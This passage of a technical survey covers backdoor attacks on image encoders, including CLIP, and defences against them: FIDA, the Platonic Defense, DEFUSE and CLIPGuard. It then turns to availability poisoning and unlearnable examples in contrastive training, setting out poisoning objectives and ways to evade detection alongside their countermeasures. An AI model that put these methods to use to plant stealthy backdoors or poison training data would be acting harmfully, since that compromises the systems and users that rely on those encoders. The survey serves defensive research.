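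One test used an encoder trained on photographs from Wikipedia and IMDb to classify people by race. Without the instability term, the attack succeeded 99.65% of the time before SymND filtered the images and 1.2% afterwards. With the term, it succeeded 99.82% of the time both before and after filtering. Across six combinations of datasets and tasks, FIDA's success rate was 97.5–99.9%, and SymND did not lower it in any.

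Two other detectors also did poorly. ASSET, which is designed to separate poisoned from clean examples by their loss, detected 0.08% of triggered images. DeDe detected most of them at its standard threshold, but it also flagged 95.7% of clean images.

The attack lowered the clean accuracy of an encoder trained on FairFace, a collection balanced by race, from 79.7% to 76.5% on race and from 71.5% to 65.5% on emotions. Chen and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy negligible, which holds for the encoder trained on Wikipedia and IMDb photographs but not for this one. An attack without the instability term lowered accuracy about as much, so the term is probably not the cause.

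Chen and colleagues say that FIDA makes the unusual stability of triggered embeddings less noticeable, but doesn't make them behave like clean ones in every respect. A defender who knows about FIDA could therefore flag embeddings that are unusually *unstable*. Adding similar noise to every image might also stop the trigger from working, with some loss of accuracy.

### The Platonic Defense: asking a second encoder

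DSBA and FIDA are designed to make triggered embeddings look normal, but a working backdoor still gives a triggered picture of a dog an embedding that doesn't fit a dog. *The Platonic Defense* exploits this mismatch by passing the same image through other encoders that the defender trusts. It draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained independently come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways.

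The defender can't compare the embeddings directly, since encoders use different numbers of dimensions and arrange them differently. The defence therefore trains small networks to translate all embeddings into a common space, followed by a transformer that lets them draw on one another. If *h* is the result for the suspect encoder and *h*₁ to *h*ₖ are the results for *K* reference encoders, the score is

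$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h, h_k) + \beta$$

where α and β are learned numbers. *E*, the energy, is low when the encoders agree. Training uses only clean images. Embeddings of the same image serve as matching examples, and combinations of embeddings from different images serve as mismatched ones. At test time, the defender flags images with high energy.

The study also derives a guarantee. For an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched examples is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder's embedding and the references, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the share of errors of each kind is at most

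$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

where γ is the gap for the trained energy function and κ limits how widely the scores spread. If the gap is four times κ, the bound is about 14%. If it is eight times κ, the bound is 0.03%.

The guarantee applies to images mismatched at random, which is an easier problem than the real one when the target class resembles the true class. For face encoders, a general-purpose reference might also be unreliable for checking whether an embedding matches someone's age or expression.

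A second version repairs the embedding instead of only flagging it. The defender adds random noise to clean embeddings and trains a network to remove it, using the reference embeddings as a guide. At test time, this network moves a suspicious embedding towards one that agrees with the references.

The main tests used two references, DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text. Against seven attacks on image-only encoders, including BadEncoder and DRUPE, repair lowered the average success rate from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.5%. On CLIP, repair lowered the success rate of two backdoor attacks to 0%, and accuracy was 64.0% on clean images and 54.8% on triggered ones. The defence was weaker against ordinary adversarial examples, which still succeeded 36.3% of the time.

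The defender needs only the suspect encoder's outputs, not its weights or training data. But much of the defence's success may come from the trusted reference encoders, since the repair network can take the image's content from them. A user with two trusted encoders could instead build the classifier on one of them and discard the suspect encoder. The defence makes more sense when a larger system already depends on the suspect encoder, such as a language model trained to take its embeddings as input.

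The study considered an attacker who knows about the defence and can corrupt the references. It used DINOv2, SigLIP2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec as references.

| Corrupted references | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| One, not SigLIP2 | 0.0% | 59–60% |
| SigLIP2 only | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Two, not SigLIP2 | 0.0–0.5% | 49–53% |
| Two, including SigLIP2 | 46–78% | 4–7% |
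| Three, not SigLIP2 | 3.9% | 34.3% |
| All four | 100% | 0.0% |

The defence depends heavily on SigLIP2. Corrupting SigLIP2 alone weakened it more than corrupting all three other references did. The main tests used only one reference besides SigLIP2, so a corrupted SigLIP2 would probably do even more damage there.

The attacker in this experiment has already corrupted a reference, so the results don't show how difficult that would be. Most patterns made for one encoder transfer poorly to others, which helps the defender. But public encoders often learn from overlapping web data, so the same poisoned or accidental pattern could affect several of them. Huang and colleagues found a birthday-cake backdoor in an OpenCLIP model, so a popular encoder isn't necessarily a clean reference.

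### DEFUSE: turning embeddings back into pictures

To reconstruct a picture from the suspect embedding, DEFUSE starts from Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that normally works from text, and replaces the text with the suspect encoder's embedding, converted into four short vectors. The defender trains this conversion and the parts of the generator that read its input, and leaves the rest unchanged. If *g* is the finished generator and φ is DINOv2, the score for an image *x* is

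$$s(x) = \cos\big(\varphi(x),\ \varphi(g(f(x)))\big)$$

DEFUSE flags images with a low score.

Comparing pixels would not work well because an embedding leaves out many details, so a reconstructed dog may face the other way or stand on different grass. For BadEncoder, pixel comparison gave an AUC of 0.69, while DINOv2 similarity gave 0.93. For the captioned-image backdoor of Carlini and Terzis, the figures were 0.74 and 0.997.

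The defender needs the suspect encoder's outputs, the two public models and a large set of images. The study used images from the 900 ImageNet classes outside its test set, none of them poisoned. In a separate test, adding up to 30,000 poisoned images, about 3.3% of the total, worsened detection only slightly. Each check also requires generating a picture, and the best results took at least 20 steps.

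DEFUSE achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.81 to 0.96 across seven attacks, four that poison the training data and three that control the training process. Against BadEncoder, it detected 93.4% of triggered images, and 84.3% of the images it flagged were triggered. DECREE detected 0.1% in the same comparison, but the test scored individual images, and DECREE is designed to judge a whole encoder.

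These figures would be much worse in a deployed system, where few images carry a trigger. If half the test images carried one, the figures for BadEncoder imply that DEFUSE also flagged about 17% of clean images. At that rate, among 10,000 images with 100 triggered ones, it would catch 93 triggered images and flag about 1,700 clean ones. In the study's own test with 1% triggered images, each detector could discard at most 10% of the data, and almost all of them failed, though DEFUSE and the outlier detector of Huang and colleagues cut the success of Carlini and Terzis's attack to 10% or less.

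DEFUSE can also replace a suspicious image with a partly regenerated one. This reduced the success rate of Carlini and Terzis's attack from 95.2% to 8.0%, but accuracy on these images rose only from 0% to 22.0% because the model assigned most of them to other wrong classes.

The study also tested DEFUSE against an attacker who knows the whole pipeline. The attacker used projected gradient descent with a budget of 16/255 to make the reconstruction agree with the image. DEFUSE's AUC fell to 0.78, but recovered to 0.90 when the defender first added random noise to the images.

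Neither figure shows how well DEFUSE resists an informed attacker. The attack optimised only the agreement between image and reconstruction, not the backdoor's success, so it could have increased agreement by moving the embedding away from the target, which would disable the backdoor. It also didn't account for the added noise. A stronger attacker would keep the embedding near the target and average the search over many random samples of the noise.

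### Finding and repainting the suspicious region

The defences so far judge the whole image. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces CLIPGuard, which tries to find the trigger and paint over it. The idea is that hiding a small trigger moves a CLIP embedding much further than hiding an ordinary part of the image.

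CLIPGuard first divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. In the most sensitive areas, a segmentation model outlines separate objects or patches. CLIPGuard fills in each candidate region with plausible background and calculates the score

$$\alpha\, \|f(\hat{x}_s) - f(x)\|_2 \;+\; \beta\, \big(\text{average drop in similarity to the top text matches}\big)$$

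where *x̂*ₛ is the image with region *s* filled in. A high score means that the region strongly influenced both the embedding and the predicted class. CLIPGuard then keeps the repaired version of that region and leaves the rest of the picture alone.

A photograph of a dog may carry a patch that makes CLIP classify it as a lorry. Painting over a piece of grass leaves the prediction almost unchanged, but painting over the patch removes most of the image's similarity to "a photo of a lorry". Painting over the dog's face in a clean photograph may also change the embedding a lot, so some repairs will damage harmless images.

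The defender needs the embeddings and similarity scores, but not the weights or training data. CLIPGuard also needs a segmentation model and a way to fill in the gaps in an image, such as Stable Diffusion. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say that CLIPGuard needs no clean validation data, but someone still has to set the first threshold, which depends on the dataset.

They tested the defence on CLIP vision transformers that they had backdoored by poisoning 10% of the fine-tuning images, but did not test it on BadEncoder. On STL-10, the average success rate of four conventional attacks fell from 98.4% to 3.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average success rate fell from 98.1% to 4.2%, and clean accuracy from 58.3% to 54.7%. The success rate of BadCLIP, a backdoor attack designed for CLIP, fell from 98.2% to 3.3% on STL-10. With an 8-by-8 grid,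 checking an image took 0.16 seconds on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the ImageNet subset.

The ten classes in the ImageNet subset were chosen because they are easy to tell apart, so 58% clean accuracy before any defence is surprisingly low for CLIP. The poisoned fine-tuning may have damaged the encoder, in which case the results are weaker evidence about backdoors in an encoder that still works well.

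Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no attack by someone who knew about CLIPGuard. Such an attacker could spread the trigger faintly over the whole image, as CTRL does, or place several copies so that hiding any one of them changes little. CLIPGuard can work against triggers that aren't solid patches, since it reduced the success of a semi-transparent overlay to about 6% on both datasets. DSBA's triggers would be a harder test because they are faint and differ from image to image.

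## Data altered so that self-supervised training fails

Unlike a backdoor, availability poisoning makes an encoder bad at everything. The attacker does this with faint changes to the training images.

People may alter data in this way for sabotage or for protection. As an example of sabotage, *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) cites accusations that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab poisoned competitors' products, which the company denied. Protection might mean altering photographs of people so that a company can't use them to train a face recogniser. Researchers call images altered for protection unlearnable examples. In this case, the "attacker" is the owner of the images, and the "victim" is whoever collects them without permission.

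### Giving away the answer

Tao and colleagues tested the attack on rotation prediction, in which a network works out how far an image has been turned. Each image has a correct angle, so an attacker can add a pattern that indicates it. In the simplest of their five attacks, all images turned by the same angle get the same faint random pattern. The network can then predict the angle from the pattern without recognising anything in the picture.

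The attacks largely compromised the rotation task, and the resulting embeddings were poor for classifying clean images. Adversarial training improved the embeddings under every attack. Tao and colleagues even found these improved embeddings slightly better than those from ordinary training on unaltered images.

They also explain why adversarial training helps. If the attacker changed each image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered version. Adversarial training looks for the worst image within that distance, and the loss there is at least as high as the loss on the original. For a classifier *f*,

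$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f, \text{original data}) \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f, \text{altered data})$$

where the left side is the average loss on the original images and the right side is the average worst-case loss around the altered ones. Lowering the right side therefore limits the left, provided that the trainer's budget is at least as large as the attacker's.

With labelled CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, the random patterns cut a classifier's accuracy from 94.6% to 10.1%, and adversarial training brought it back to 84.6%. But adversarial training on clean data reached only 85.2%, so a trainer who uses it as a precaution loses about nine points even if nobody has altered the data.

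### Making the contrastive loss easy to lower

SimCLR has no fixed set of answers to mark. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, instead look for noise that makes two views of the same image easy to match. Their method, contrastive poisoning, solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(f_\theta;\ \{x_i + \delta_i\}\big)$$

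where δᵢ is the noise for image *x*ᵢ and ε is 8/255. RoCL's adversarial training has a maximum in place of the inner minimum, because it searches for changes that make the task harder. Here the noise helps the encoder to succeed without learning anything useful.

The attacker alternates between training a stand-in encoder and training the noise. To make separate noise for each image, He and colleagues ran 600 rounds, each with 100 updates to the encoder and 100 to the noise.

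In the worked example for SimCLR, a poor encoder gave two views of a photograph a similarity of 0.2, and the loss was about 0.97. If noise raises that similarity to 1 and leaves the negatives at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.29, although the encoder would still give two clean views a similarity of only 0.2. Training therefore does much less to improve how the encoder handles the picture itself. When He and colleagues measured this effect, they found that after training on altered images, the cosine distance between two altered views was always close to zero, while for clean views it could be as large as one.

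The noise must survive SimCLR's random alterations. Converting an image to grey, for example, adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. Noise that raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4 almost disappears because it changes the grey value by only 0.04, whereas noise that raises all three colours by 8 also raises the grey value by 8. To find noise that survives, the attacker applies random alterations during the search and computes gradients back through them to the original pixels. This is possible because cropping, resizing, flipping and recolouring all have usable gradients.

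MoCo and BYOL each have a second, slowly changing encoder that normally receives no gradients. The attacker must also compute gradients through this encoder to learn how the noise affects its output. Including these gradients lowered the victim's accuracy from 74.8% to 55.1% for MoCo and from 79.9% to 59.6% for BYOL.

### Accuracy before and after

The next table gives linear-probe accuracy when the attacker altered every training image and knew the victim's training method. The probe itself learned from clean, labelled images.

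| Dataset and method | Clean data | Random noise | Optimised, per image | Optimised, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8% | 90.4% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCoV2 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2% | 90.7% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6% | 58.5% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3% | 67.5% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

The damage carries over to other tasks. When SimCLR was trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on STL-10 fell from 78.2% to 43.1%. The encoders were still partly useful, since guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

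Per-image noise is less effective when the attacker doesn't know the training method. Noise made for SimCLR left accuracy at 82.0% for MoCo and 85.4% for BYOL. Per-class noise, one pattern shared by all images of a class, transfers much better. When He and colleagues made it with BYOL, accuracy was between 57% and 62% for all three methods. However, the attacker needs class labels to make per-class noise.

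### How much of the data must change

He and colleagues also altered only part of CIFAR-10 and compared the result with training on the unaltered part alone.

| Share altered | All images | Unaltered images only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

An attacker who wants self-supervised training to fail must alter most of the dataset. When half the images are altered, accuracy is only eight points below that of an encoder trained on clean data, and nearly all of that loss comes from having fewer good images. No outsider controls that much of a large web dataset. By contrast, Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning 0.01% of its training data.

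The same figures look better for an owner who wants to keep images from improving a trainer's model. At 20%, the altered images added 0.2 points to what the trainer could achieve without them, so they were nearly useless as training data, though they did not harm the model. Protection can also be selective. *ARMOR* (2025), which presents a method for making unlearnable examples that survive data augmentation, reports that protecting five of CIFAR-10's ten classes left a classifier with 7.4% accuracy on those classes and 96.3% on the rest.

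### Noise made for the other kind of training

Noise designed to make supervised training fail mostly doesn't work against contrastive training. This noise tends to form one cluster per class, so a classifier can learn the noise instead of the objects. Contrastive training doesn't use class labels, and its stronger augmentations can destroy the noise pattern. Noise designed against contrastive training also tends to fail against supervised training, because noise that helps match two views of an image doesn't necessarily reveal its class. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports poor transfer in both directions.

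The size of the gap depends on whether the linear probe is trained on clean or altered images. He and colleagues used clean images, while Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) used altered ones in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The supervised figures in its first two rows come from He and colleagues, and those in the third come from Wang, Zhu and Gao.

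| Noise | Supervised | SimCLR, clean probe | SimCLR, altered probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples (supervised) | 19.9% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning (supervised) | 8.7% | 81.5% | 48.4% |
| Contrastive poisoning, made with SimCLR | 94.5% | 44.9% | 38.7% |

Adversarial poisoning puts ordinary adversarial examples into the training set. When the probe is trained on altered images, this attack damages SimCLR almost as much as contrastive poisoning does, which contradicts He and colleagues' claim that only their contrastive poisoning is effective against contrastive learning. Wang, Zhu and Gao found that training the probe on clean images weakens supervised attacks but barely affects contrastive poisoning. Under a supervised attack, clean and altered images have embeddings in different regions, so boundaries learned on one set don't fit the other. The embeddings of clean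 images still contain useful information, which a probe trained on them can recover.

Wang, Zhu and Gao defend training the probe on altered images by arguing that a collector has no access to the unprotected originals. That is true of the owner's images, but a company can often label a few thousand other pictures. Classifiers built on a reusable encoder are normally trained on new data.

He and colleagues state that contrastive poisoning defeats supervised learning, but the 94.5% in the table also shows that it does not always do so. They showed this for per-class noise, which cut supervised accuracy to about 10%, but such noise marks the class directly. Per-image noise made with SimCLR or MoCo had almost no effect. Per-image noise made with BYOL cut accuracy to 11.0% on CIFAR-10 but had almost no effect on CIFAR-100.

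A data owner can't know whether a collector will use supervised or contrastive training, so later methods aim to disrupt both. Wang, Zhu and Gao optimise noise against a supervised classifier, but apply SimCLR's strong augmentations while doing so. They found that training a classifier this way also lowers the contrastive loss, so the resulting noise works against both kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, increasing the augmentation strength during optimisation from zero to their chosen level lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 83.5% to 52.4%. On ImageNet-100, their method cut supervised accuracy from 77.8% to 5.1% and SimCLR's from 61.8% to 5.2%. The method took 2.7 hours on CIFAR images, compared with 48 hours for contrastive poisoning on the same device.

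Another approach filters the images instead of adding noise. An earlier method, CUDA, blurs each class with its own random filter, and the blur survives cropping and recolouring because it affects the whole image. In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) found that CUDA still left self-supervised accuracy around 70%, and that a stronger filter visibly blurred the images. They follow the blur with a second filter that imperfectly reverses it, which sharpens the image but leaves a class-specific trace. They report that this outperforms eight earlier methods in both kinds of training. Like the noise of Wang, Zhu and Gao, it requires class labels.

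### What a trainer can do about it

He and colleagues tested several defences with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, where a clean encoder reaches 91.8%.

| Defence | Per-image noise | Per-class noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 68.9% |
| Weak random noise | 54.1% | 90.3% |
| Cutting out a square | 47.7% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Matrix completion | 85.6% | 88.2% |

Adding weak random noise nearly removes the effect of per-class noise. Huang and colleagues point out that a trainer can also average the images of a class to estimate their shared noise pattern.

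Matrix completion deletes a quarter of the pixels at random and fills them in from the image's broad structure, which removes much of the fine noise. It also loses some detail, requires extra processing, and leaves the encoder four to six points less accurate than one trained on clean data. He et al. didn't optimise the noise to withstand this defence, so an attacker who expects it might do better.

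Adversarial training also did well, recovering about three quarters of the accuracy lost to per-image noise, although He and colleagues write in their introduction that it "cannot defend against contrastive poisoning". It takes a lot of computing time and lowers accuracy on clean images, as in Tao and colleagues' test with labelled images.

The simplest remedy is to add clean data. Tao and colleagues found that ordinary training on altered house-number images improved steadily as they added unaltered ones. But when 90% of CIFAR-10 is altered, the trainer would do better to discard the altered images than to mix them with the clean ones, which requires knowing which images were altered.

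Defences can also weaken the newer noise of Wang, Zhu and Gao. In their tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised SimCLR's accuracy from 52.4% to 80.9%, and cleaning the images with a diffusion model raised it to 83.1%. For supervised training, JPEG compression raised accuracy from 18.9% to 84.9%. They did not test these defences on ImageNet-100, where the noise was much more effective.

### Captions, pretrained networks and later collectors

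Image noise alone protects captioned images poorly. CLIP learns from captions, which are scattered over the embedding space, so it has no small set of classes to associate with the noise. In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) therefore also add a few words to the start of each caption. They optimise the noise with projected gradient descent and the words with HotFlip, so that CLIP learns to match the noise with the words and ignores the rest. They describe retrieval results after protection as "nearly half of random guessing". However, they used small training sets. A collector could also remove the added words by replacing the captions with machine-written ones. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) lists a 2025 successor, T2UE, which generates the noise from text descriptions.

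The effect on masked autoencoders is largely unknown. Their loss doesn't compare views, so noise that makes views easy to match has no obvious effect on it. Noise that makes hidden patches easy to predict might work better.

Most of these tests also assume that the collector trains a network from scratch, which fewer people now do. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of supervised noise on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 12–18% when the collector trained from scratch. It rose to 43–79% when the collector started from a pretrained network and froze the first two of its four blocks, compared with 90.5% on clean images. The frozen layers had already learned to respond to natural shapes and passed on less of the noise. They propose noise that imitates natural content in the early layers and report that pretraining weakens it less. *When Priors Backfire*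 (2026) also finds that pretraining weakens unlearnable examples.

Protection therefore works mainly against collectors who train in the ordinary way and don't check their data. A collector who adapts can usually recover most of the lost accuracy on small images, though this takes extra computing time. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) claims stronger protection, because adversarial training on its protected images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the originals. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, by about nine points in Tao and colleagues' test, so the noise may account for little more than half of that gap.

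The same paper notes that owners can't change images after publishing them. A collector can keep the files and try again with defences developed later.
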